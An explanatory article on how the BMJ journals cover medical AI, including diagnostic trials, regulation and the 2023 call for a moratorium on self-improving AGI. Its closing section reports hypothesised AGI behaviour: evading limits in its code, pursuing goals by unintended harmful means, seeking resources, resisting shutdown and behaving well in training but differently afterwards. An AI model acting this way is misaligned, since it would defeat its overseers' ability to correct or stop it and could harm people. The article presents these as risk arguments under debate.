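# The BMJ journals on medical AI and AI existential risk

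## The BMJ journals and their research on medical AI

The BMJ, formerly the British Medical Journal, is a weekly medical journal that dates back to 1840. It and its sister titles, together called the BMJ journals, have published a growing body of work on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work is about how well medical AI tools detect disease and what rules their makers should follow. A smaller part is about whether advanced AI could threaten human survival.

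The British Medical Association, the professional body and trade union of UK doctors, wholly owns the publisher, BMJ Group, according to the group's impact report (BMJ Group, 2025). The BMJ has editorial freedom from the association, according to the Wikipedia article *The BMJ*. Papers on AI appear across the group's journals. The BMJ publishes large evidence reviews. BMJ Global Health published the 2023 call for a moratorium on self-improving AI, and the Journal of Medical Ethics has published objections to such warnings. BMJ Health & Care Informatics covers computing in health services. The most specialised title is BMJ Digital Health & AI, an open access journal that dates from 2024 and is wholly owned by BMJ Group, according to its *About* page. A companion journal, BMJ Connections Digital Health & AI, had launched by early 2026 and also accepts negative results, as its editor explained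 in BMJ Future Health's *Ask the editor* (2026).

Articles in these journals differ in authority. A research paper reports new data or a systematic search of existing studies, and The BMJ usually publishes the reviewers' comments beside it. One editor's letter, The BMJ's *Decision on Manuscript ID BMJ-2019-052733.R1* (2019), mentions seven reviewers and a statistical consultant for a single paper. An analysis article argues a case from published evidence and adds no new data. It may still go to outside reviewers, as the 2023 moratorium paper did, but that paper's press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, labels the evidence "Analysis; Opinion". Editorials are shorter and often come from invited experts. In a typical example, Tayyar Madabushi and Jones of the University of Bath wrote *Large language models in healthcare information research*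 (2024) for BMJ Quality & Safety, which accepted it 20 days after receiving it. Unless an article states otherwise, it presents its authors' views, not the publisher's.

Nearly all the AI in the medical studies is narrow AI, built for a limited range of tasks such as reading mammograms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could learn and perform the full range of tasks that humans can. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Evidence about narrow AI is hard to apply to arguments about AGI. For example, a trial of a mammography tool cannot show whether AGI would be dangerous.

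### AI against clinicians

By 2020 news outlets were running headlines that AI could spot lung cancer a year before doctors and diagnose skin cancer better than they could. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined the research behind such claims in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, looking for studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning with human experts in reading medical images. Deep learning uses a many-layered network that learns features from labelled examples without anyone specifying which features matter. For example, engineers might train a network on chest radiographs tagged "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no pneumothorax", and it learns to link certain patterns of pixels with the tag.

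The search found 81 non-randomised studies and 10 registered randomised trials. In 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers described their AI as at least comparable with clinicians. The evidence for these claims was often weak. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers collected new cases instead of reusing old ones, and only six of those nine took place in a working clinic. The median study compared the AI with just four experts. Outsiders could obtain the data for four studies and the code for six. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias. In 23 abstracts, the researchers called the AI superior to clinicians, and none of them added that prospective trials were still necessary.

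A study at high risk of bias can still have a correct result. Nagendran and colleagues did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in specialty and outcome, so their review gives no overall estimate of how well the AI performed. It does show that most of the published comparisons could not support the confident claims in their abstracts.

Two of the randomised trials had finished by then, with very different results. One enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China and compared an AI platform for cataract with senior consultants. The platform's diagnoses were 87% accurate, against 99% for the consultants and 98% for the same platform in an earlier non-randomised test. The accuracy of its treatment advice fell further, from 93% in the earlier test to 71% in the trial. It recommended surgery for more than half of the children who needed only follow-up (a specificity of 44%).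 Patients got their answer in 2.8 minutes instead of 8.5 and were slightly more satisfied.

The other trial involved 1058 patients having a colonoscopy, half of them with a system that gave a sound and a visual alert when it detected a polyp. Doctors using it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. They also found more than twice as many hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless (114 compared with 52). Because the doctors knew when the system was on, the same team then started a trial with a sham AI as the comparison.

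### Breast screening and the trouble with laboratory accuracy

Breast screening seemed well suited to AI because the work is repetitive and radiologists miss between 15% and 35% of cancers. The UK National Screening Committee therefore commissioned a review of the evidence, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), published in The BMJ. The review included only studies that had tested a system on women from a different place than its training data, or in a laboratory reading exercise. Twelve studies qualified, covering 131 822 women, but none tested AI prospectively in screening practice.

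The results differed by type of study. Three large retrospective studies, with 79 910 women, compared AI systems' readings of old mammograms with the original radiologists' decisions. Of 36 systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists reaching a consensus. But in five small laboratory studies, with 1086 women in total, all five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist, whether used alone or as an aid.

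Freeman and colleagues had good reason to give the larger studies more weight, but those studies were also biased, in favour of the radiologist. Women whom the original radiologist recalled had further tests, which made doctors more likely to find any cancer, but women whom only the AI would have recalled had no such tests at the time, so their cancers could go unrecorded. Following the women for a year or more reduced this bias but could not remove it.

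A larger defect of the five laboratory studies was that nearly half the women in them had cancer (520 of 1086), whereas screening detects cancer in 0.6% to 0.8% of women. The table shows why this matters by applying the same test to 10,000 people in two settings. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90 of every 100 who are well.

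| Setting | Ill | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory set, half of them ill | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Screening, 1% of them ill | 100 | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows. In the screening row, though, 9,900 people are well, and a 10% error rate among them produces 990 false alarms alongside the 90 correct ones, so eleven out of twelve people recalled would have nothing wrong with them. A developer who reports only the laboratory figure describes the test accurately but tells readers very little about its effect on a screening programme.

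Besides the problem of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity can be lower outside the laboratory, as they were for the cataract platform. Freeman and colleagues point to "shortcut" learning as one cause. Some systems for detecting covid-19 in images had relied on incidental features that were correlated with the disease, not on signs of the disease itself. They also worried that AI might raise the cancer detection rate but leave women worse off, by picking up more low-grade changes that would never have harmed them.

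### What randomised trials have added

The evidence has changed substantially since 2021, and the conclusions of both reviews are now out of date. The largest advance in breast screening was Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105 934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The trial did not test AI as a replacement for radiologists, the use that Freeman and colleagues had judged most firmly against.

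The first analysis, of about 80,000 women, was encouraging but fell just short of statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when all participants were included, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result, are a better guide than the number of cancers detected, since some detected cancers might never have caused illness. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in The Lancet, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group.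 The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the upper end was just within the limit. AI support was therefore no worse by the trial's own standard, but the data do not show that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The arithmetic used for the invented test also applies to those rates. Among 10,000 women, reading with AI would find about 64 cancers and raise about 150 false alarms, so roughly 30% of the women recalled would have cancer. Standard reading would find about 50 cancers and raise about as many false alarms as reading with AI, so the share would be 25%. These shares are this high mainly because specificity is high; at 90% specificity, there would be nearly 1,000 false alarms.

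The main complaint in 2021 was that nobody had tested AI prospectively in a screening programme, and MASAI has now done so. The worry about harmless cancers remains. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. But as Sánchez points out, none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

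Colonoscopy shows a similar pattern. In a later trial with 685 patients, computer-aided detection raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by catching small ones. Sánchez notes that neither this trial nor the earlier one with 1058 patients measured cancer itself. Routine use of AI may also make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In one before-and-after study, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. This design cannot rule out other causes, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

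### Guidelines for reporting and appraisal

Nagendran and colleagues graded their 81 studies against TRIPOD, a reporting guideline, which is an agreed list of what studies of prediction models must disclose so that readers can judge them. TRIPOD was a poor fit for deep learning. Many of its 37 items concern predictors such as age or medical history, but the only predictors in the imaging studies were almost always pixels, so the reviewers cut the list to 29 items. Even then, for 12 of those items, fewer than half of the studies complied.

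Versions for AI have since appeared. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends CONSORT, the list for randomised trials, and one of its added items requires researchers to state which version of the algorithm they used. Software changes, so when a tool scores 98% in one study and 87% in the next, a reader needs to know whether both studies tested the same version. TRIPOD+AI (2024), led by Gary Collins, who also worked on the 2020 review, covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, with or without machine learning. One of its items requires researchers to say whether others can get the code for their analysis, but they don't have to share it.

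PROBAST+AI (2025) is instead a tool for people appraising a finished study. They answer set questions, then rate the quality of a model's development or the risk of bias in its evaluation. One question is whether the researchers used appropriate data sources. An appraiser should hesitate over that question if cancers were added to a mammography test set until they made up nearly half the cases.

Good reporting does not guarantee a good tool, or even a good study. The report of the cataract trial met 31 of the 37 items on the original CONSORT checklist, but the trial found that the AI did worse than the doctors. Conversely, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology* warns that reviewers may mark down a sound but badly reported study because they lack the information to judge it. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* stresses in its discussion of CONSORT-AI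 that a guideline is effective only if journals insist on it.

### Large language models

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, may perform differently in use than in laboratory tests because the person typing the question affects the result. The journals' evaluations of these models have appeared mainly in The BMJ's sister titles. For an audit in BMJ Open, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok in February 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They judged 30% of the answers "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic", according to AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical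 information half of the time*.

That makes about half, and the figure was widely reported. The team wrote its questions to push the chatbots towards misleading answers, so the error rate is probably higher than people would see with neutral questions, as ScienceAlert pointed out. The audit, published in April 2026, tested the free versions available in February 2025, and the companies have released much stronger models since the test. It is therefore better evidence that chatbots could be led into errors than of how often they make them today.

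In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to ordinary practice. They compared the answers of five models with those of Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 5107 clinical scenarios. Panels of doctors, who did not know which answers came from a machine, scored each one for accuracy, safety, communication and fit with local conditions. The BMJ Open audit had no human comparison group, so readers cannot tell whether a 50% rate of problematic answers is worse than what people would otherwise hear.

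Written cases do not test how well a chatbot handles real patients. According to a column from The BMJ, republished by BMJ Future Health (2026), chatbots reach the right diagnosis far more often with AI-simulated patients than with real people, who leave out symptoms and add distracting details. Access to a good model does not necessarily help doctors either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is old by now, but a stronger model would not necessarily close the gap between what the model can do alone and what doctors get out of it.

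More recent evidence from practice is somewhat better. ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in which general practitioners with a generative AI tool made better diagnostic assessments and treatment plans than those without it. Their patients' health did not measurably improve in the short term. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors with training in AI. That result is directly relevant to Toro-Tobon's argument in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that rules for AI products should not rely on doctors to catch the products' errors.

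## What BMJ editorials and analyses say about regulating medical AI

Authors who write about regulation in The BMJ generally accept medical AI, provided its makers, health services and regulators share the work of proving it is safe and checking it stays safe. They want conditions on its use, whereas the 2023 moratorium paper called for a ban on some kinds of AI. Much of their disagreement is about how far a doctor can serve as the safety check.

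### The clinician as failsafe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI tool's output before anyone acts on it, which is usually called having a "clinician in the loop". Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in The BMJ in May 2026 that this practice is shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it.

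In their example, an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound during a routine examination, sees a nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag and the tool is wrong, the patient goes through unnecessary and possibly harmful care, probably starting with a biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they immediately have extra work documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying why there will be no biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer has gone untreated for longer and the doctor could face a claim for the delay.

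Missing a cancer is worse for the doctor than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, because a written record shows that the doctor dismissed a warning, whereas the biopsy at least followed one. A doctor who is fairly sure that a flag is wrong therefore still has a reason to accept it. If many doctors do so, their review stops filtering out false alarms, which make up most of the flags when a disease is rare.

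The tool's maker faces little legal risk in either case. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, but when a doctor wrongly overrides a correct warning, the product has worked. When a doctor accepts a false alarm, the patient might have a claim against the maker, but every diagnostic test produces some false alarms, so a single one is weak evidence of a defect. The doctor's legal risk varies by country. NHS hospitals normally answer for the negligence of the doctors they employ, so a British hospital doctor is more likely to face a complaint or disciplinary investigation than to have to pay damages.

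Doctors are also supposed to review tools that no regulator has examined, and they may be the only check on those tools. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated because it counts as medical device software. Risk scores in emergency departments, however, are often unregulated local products. Much of the generative AI in general practice is also unregulated, and it is often general-purpose software.

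The arrangement works only if busy clinicians can reliably spot the errors of a system whose reasoning they cannot see. The trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI suggests that they often can't. In The Lancet in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argued that time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias (trusting a machine's answer too readily) often reduce clinicians' review to a cursory approval, according to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a post on a health information forum.

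Other authors in the BMJ journals disagree about whether humans should review AI output. In *AI vs doctors*, a post on a BMJ blog about Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) call human-in-the-loop systems imperative. They want independent evaluation and regulatory oversight before anyone relies on Microsoft's claim that the system cuts testing costs by about 20%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an opinion article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, starts from studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI. If that holds in practice, a doctor's review will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The article concedes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical work.

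These positions are easier to reconcile if oversight is a matter of degree. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say that for oversight to protect patients, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The endocrinologist has the authority and the means to intervene, but may not know why the tool flagged the nodule, and only the tool's maker can do much to change that.

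### AI as a third party in the consultation

A doctor's review also doesn't cover any AI the patient has used. In November 2025 the BMJ began a series on this called "triadic care", meaning care shaped jointly by clinicians, patients and AI. In the first article, David Navarro and colleagues describe how doctors and patients already use AI in consultations, according to BMJ Group's *New BMJ series explores how AI is reshaping traditional doctor-patient interactions*. They argue that the doctor's job is moving from knowing the answer to helping patients interpret AI answers. For example, a patient might bring in a chatbot's list of possible causes for a headache, and the doctor would explain which fit the patient's age and history.

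Navarro and colleagues propose fairly modest remedies: standards for documenting AI use, technology that is transparent about what it does, and research on how AI changes the relationship. InSight+ (2025), an Australian medical magazine, turned these into advice for general practitioners, who can ask patients about their AI use and record their own. Such records would also help with liability, because without them it would be hard to establish what part a chatbot played in an error.

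In the editorial published with the series, Sandeep Reddy and colleagues write that regulation is inconsistent between countries, that many healthcare organisations deploy AI without basic governance, and that technology companies face limited accountability. They say healthcare organisations should have governance structures in place before they deploy AI widely, and regulators should write guidelines flexible enough to keep pace with the technology without lowering the standard for safety and efficacy. They want companies to be open about post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product after it goes on sale, and to adopt clear accountability mechanisms. They also want professional associations and licensing bodies to make AI training compulsory and revise liability frameworks to reflect triadic care.

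The last of these demands is the weakest. Licensing bodies can set standards of conduct, which courts may take into account, but only legislators and judges can change who pays when a product injures someone. Compulsory training is sensible but limited because it adds to the clinician's burden, the reason Toro-Tobon and colleagues give.

### Surveillance after approval

Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's patient safety commissioner, told The BMJ in June 2026 that monitoring of AI tools after approval needed to be "beefed up" to protect doctors as well as patients. Patient Safety Learning's *AI medical tools need stricter checks to protect patients, safety commissioner says* (2026) gives her reasons. Medicines must meet an extremely high standard before they reach the market, but companies launch and update AI products quickly. An AI tool can also change once it is in use, and the patients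 it is used on may differ from those in its training data. Hughes said it was vital to settle who is liable when AI tools harm patients, which she expects to happen.

British doctors and patients can report suspected problems with medicines and devices through the Yellow Card scheme. Hughes mentioned it alongside "always-on" monitoring, which is probably more important for AI. Suppose a tool that misses 10% of cancers begins to miss 20% after hospitals replace their scanners. At a hospital where it reads images from 20 cancer patients a year, it would miss about four cancers instead of two, and that difference could easily be chance. Across 100 such hospitals, misses would rise from about 200 to 400, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance. No single doctor would have anything striking to report, so someone has to collect and compare results from all the hospitals.

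Hughes linked stronger surveillance to the possibility of looser requirements before a product goes on sale. But monitoring is in some respects a poor substitute for trials, because it detects harm only after patients have suffered it and would miss some harms entirely. In breast screening, for example, detecting a harmless cancer would look like a success in the monitoring data. Only a comparison with women screened without the tool could show that it was finding too many harmless cancers.

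### The cost of slow and unclear rules

Rules can also harm patients by keeping useful tools from them. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor who chairs the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, describes delay as a potential harm to patients. A breast screening service that waits for an AI tool to be approved, for example, misses out on the saving in radiologists' time that the MASAI trial found. Denniston also says that many of the companies involved are too small to survive a long delay.

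ABHI (2026), a trade association for health technology companies, gave evidence in February to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. It said that existing legislation was sufficient for now, but that companies were unsure which software it counted as a medical device, what evidence it required and which updates needed a new assessment. According to ABHI, this uncertainty caused delays, led the health service to duplicate checks and gave an advantage to companies that skimped on compliance.

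Its best example is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The response to these tools has been generally positive, according to HIFA's *Artificial intelligence and the end of having to take notes during consultations* (2025), which discusses an editorial by Kamran Abbasi, The BMJ's editor in chief. Abbasi concluded that medicine needs "smart AI, wise humans, and trustworthy evidence" working together. But a scribe can introduce errors into the record that later doctors rely on. ABHI complained that companies that had cautiously registered their scribes as medical devices were competing for contracts with companies that made similar claims but had not registered theirs.

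The MHRA has since clarified that scribes intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under current rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This leaves much of the checking to the clinician, a safeguard that Toro-Tobon and colleagues distrust. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body is now investigating the use of these tools in hospitals and says that their safety implications are not fully understood (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

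ABHI's main remedy for slow updates is a "pre-determined change control plan". When a product is first authorised, its maker and the regulator would agree which later changes the maker can make without further approval, which it must report and which need a fresh assessment. For instance, a company might be allowed to retrain a mammography tool on images from a new scanner as long as the tool's accuracy stayed above an agreed level. ABHI also wants a single set of evidence that every NHS body would accept.

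The industry partly agrees with Hughes on monitoring. ABHI accepts that harm from AI is often indirect and cumulative, and that some higher-risk systems may need live performance data because incident reports are not enough. It wants lighter duties for "locked" algorithms, which do not change by themselves. This is reasonable for many low-risk tools, but a locked algorithm can still become less accurate when the patients or scanners change.

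The sharper disagreement is over liability. ABHI would divide responsibility between the manufacturer, whoever integrates the software into local systems, the healthcare organisation and the professional user, with users remaining accountable for their decisions. It considers the Consumer Protection Act broadly adequate and opposes further changes to the law until the Law Commission finishes its review of product liability. This is unsurprising, since its members would bear part of the cost of stricter rules. But unclear liability is bad for sales as well as for doctors. The National Commission's members agreed that unclear liability was a significant blocker to the adoption of AI, according to MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

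### What the National Commission adopted

The MHRA set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body, chaired by Denniston, with Hughes as deputy. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that 73% of those who answered the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not measure opinion among doctors or the public.

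The Commission's central proposal on speed is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would go into use early under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. Hughes had described the same exchange of easier market entry for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians in participating hospitals will presumably do much of the supervision.

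The table compares the main demands made in The BMJ with the Commission's recommendations.

| Demand | Who made it in The BMJ | What the Commission recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger monitoring after approval | Hughes; Reddy and colleagues | Continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, and a better Yellow Card scheme |
| More accountable companies | Reddy and colleagues | Safety information on each device that the public can search, and fines for manufacturers that break the law |
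| Governance in hospitals before they deploy AI | Reddy and colleagues | A toolbox with which healthcare providers assess their own readiness |
| An end to reliance on the clinician as the final check | Toro-Tobon and colleagues | Contracts that state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each supply |
| Clearer or revised liability rules | Hughes; Reddy and colleagues | Work to secure redress for patients, but no specific change to product liability law |

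The two match closely on monitoring, but Hughes helped write the report, so the agreement is not independent. The Commission is more cautious about hospitals. It objects that many AI products are self-declared as Class I, the lowest-risk device category, which leaves regulators with little understanding of their risks, yet it would let hospitals judge their own readiness. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

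The Commission also keeps the clinician in the loop, partly because the public wants human oversight. In workshops with 78 people, the Health Foundation found that this was a critical condition for accepting AI in healthcare. But a doctor who approves whatever the tool recommends would not provide the safeguard participants were asking for. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns of this outcome, in which a person stays nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in effect already made.

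The report falls further short of the demands made in The BMJ on liability than on any other issue. The Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for errors they could not realistically have prevented. It hopes that contracts will stop frontline staff from bearing all the liability. But a contract between a manufacturer and a hospital binds only those two parties. It can settle which of them eventually pays, without changing the standard by which a court or professional regulator judges the endocrinologist. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has a stake in the matter, welcomed the report but called the lack of specific recommendations on product liability law disappointing. On this point the outcome is closer to what ABHI had asked for. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, announced guidance,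 published alongside the report, on how its existing schemes apply to AI.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but most of what it has promised so far is further work. The MHRA is to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on how to manage changes to AI devices after approval, and to consult in 2027 on how to classify them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The government has undertaken only to explore options for staged authorisation. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The government also committed to improving routes to redress, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026).

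The most immediate step is a third round of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test AI devices together. This round will focus on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

The MHRA also plans to rely more on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). ABHI had asked for this, arguing that a second technical assessment adds cost and delay but no safety. Relying on foreign approvals would get tools to British patients sooner, but Hughes's point about differing populations would matter more, because the original evidence may come entirely from patients elsewhere. Monitoring in Britain would then have to catch any difference, ideally with help from data collected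 abroad. ABHI says the EU and the UK still have no effective or formal mechanism for systematically sharing post-market data on devices that enter Britain on an EU approval.

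## The case for a moratorium on self-improving AI, and how it was received

The demands for stricter regulation of medical AI assume that a tool should reach patients once its maker has shown it to be safe. In May 2023, five doctors and public health experts went further in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in BMJ Global Health. They backed calls for a moratorium on research into self-improving AGI until the law had caught up. Such AGI could raise its own abilities by changing its own code. They also wanted governments to ban certain types and uses of existing AI, and asked health professionals to campaign for AI safety.

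Two of the paper's five authors held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Ruth Mitchell chaired its board and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. David McCoy, of the United Nations University in Kuala Lumpur, and Frederik Federspiel, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, led the group, according to *Health experts ‘must raise alarm on AI threats’*, a report in The Star from the news agency AFP. Asha Asokan was the fifth author. The paper reflects these ties to disarmament. It treats AI largely as a political and military danger and proposes the kind of remedy that campaigners have sought for weapons.

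### Three threats from existing AI

Federspiel and colleagues start with narrow AI and the social determinants of health, the social, economic and political conditions that shape people's health. They argue that AI can harm people's health even when it isn't used in medicine, by making countries less free, wars deadlier or jobs scarcer.

The first threat is that AI could be used to control and manipulate people. AI can quickly sort huge sets of personal data, including camera images, which helps governments watch people and campaigns target them. Federspiel and colleagues say that at least 75 countries besides China are expanding AI surveillance. They argue that such systems, combined with deepfakes, could destroy trust and drive social conflict, which would damage public health. According to Advisory Board (2023), a healthcare research firm, McCoy told reporters that medical AI could feed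 the same surveillance, because there are too few guarantees that data collected for medicine will stay within medicine.

As evidence that manipulation has already happened, Federspiel and colleagues say that AI helped to subvert four elections: Kenya's in 2013 and 2017, the American presidential race of 2016 and the French one of 2017. This evidence is weak. Much of what is known about the 2013 Kenyan campaign comes from Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that worked on it. Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017) describes a case study on the company's website, in which the company claims to have carried out 47,000 interviews on the ground and an online campaign to mobilise young voters. The case study is an advertisement, and most of the work it describes is ordinary polling and marketing.

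In Kenya's 2017 election, President Kenyatta's party reportedly paid the data firm Cambridge Analytica $6 million, and the opposition hired Aristotle, an American data firm, according to The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the August vote because of irregularities in how officials transmitted the results, not because of targeted advertising.

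The Oxford Internet Institute's *Artificial intelligence can save democracy unless it destroys it first* describes how bots in France spread emails leaked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Macron won anyway, and his own campaign used data-driven methods similar to Cambridge Analytica's, according to the institute's *MacronLeaks changed political campaigning*. Pro-Trump bots reportedly flooded the hashtags and pages of Hillary Clinton's supporters in 2016, but a bot can be a simple script that doesn't use AI.

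None of these accounts measures how many votes changed, which would require comparing similar voters who had and had not seen the material. The four elections are a reason for concern because they show that campaigns will use whatever data tools they can buy, but they do not show that AI decided or subverted any election.

The second threat is lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without human supervision. Federspiel and colleagues warn that a standard shipping container could hold a million small drones carrying explosives and programmed to kill, and that such weapons would be cheap and could target particular kinds of people. A 2019 BMJ editorial, *Lethal autonomous weapons*, had already warned that the weapons could spread through black markets and urged health professionals to join the debate about a ban.

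The container of drones is a projection that nobody has built, but it depends on combining known components and not on any new kind of intelligence, so a moratorium on AGI would not address it. Nor would a moratorium address the danger that most concerned the physicians' federation a year later. IPPNW's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) concentrated on the risk of nuclear escalation if states use AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Only the paper's other request, for bans on certain uses of existing AI, would cover either case.

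The third threat is the loss of work. The paper cites projections that automation will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the next decade. In a passage that the news site Common Dreams quoted, it links unemployment to harmful drinking, drug use, depression and suicide. The link between unemployment and poor health is well established, though it exists partly because people who are already ill are more likely to lose their jobs. The projections are much less certain, as their tenfold range suggests. Whether mass unemployment caused by AI would be as harmful as unemployment is today would also depend on how governments shared out the gains. Federspiel and colleagues recognise this, and complain that automation has so far tended to shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

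### The pulse oximeter

The paper also lists harms within medicine, such as an "AI-driven" pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so doctors undertreated them. The Irish Times reported this example in *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023).

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. An ordinary one converts the measurement with a fixed formula and needs no AI. The error is also older than modern AI. Medical Xpress' *Study demonstrates how pulse oximeters significantly overestimate readings* (2024) describes a review of 44 studies, the earliest from the mid-1970s, with more than 733,000 readings from over 222,000 people. In January 2026 The BMJ published a large study that found the same bias in fingertip devices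 used at home, according to The Medical Republic's *Pulse oximeters may miss the mark on skin tone*.

So the harm is real, but calling it "AI-driven" is almost certainly a mistake. The example supports testing devices on every group of patients who will use them, but it provides little evidence about AI. A better example would have been a commercial algorithm described in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), which affected over 200 million people in the US health system. It used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it substantially underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help.

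### Why AGI might be dangerous

Federspiel and colleagues argue that a machine able to rewrite its own code could keep getting better at improving itself. It could learn to bypass any limits in that code and develop its own purposes. People would probably connect it to the internet, and through that to vehicles, robots and weapons. It might then attack or subjugate humans, or harm them unintentionally by disrupting systems or using up resources they depend on. Federspiel and colleagues present these scenarios as possible but do not claim they are likely.

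It largely leaves out why a very capable machine would act against people. Armitage, a GP and academic at the University of Nottingham, gives more of the reasoning. Developers have to specify a goal, and an AGI might pursue it by means they never intended. For example, an AGI told to improve maternal health might sterilise women so that none became pregnant. Many different goals would also give it the same intermediate aims, because almost any task is easier with more computing power and money, and a machine that has been switched off cannot finish its task. An AGI might therefore resist shutdown, or behave well during training and differently afterwards.

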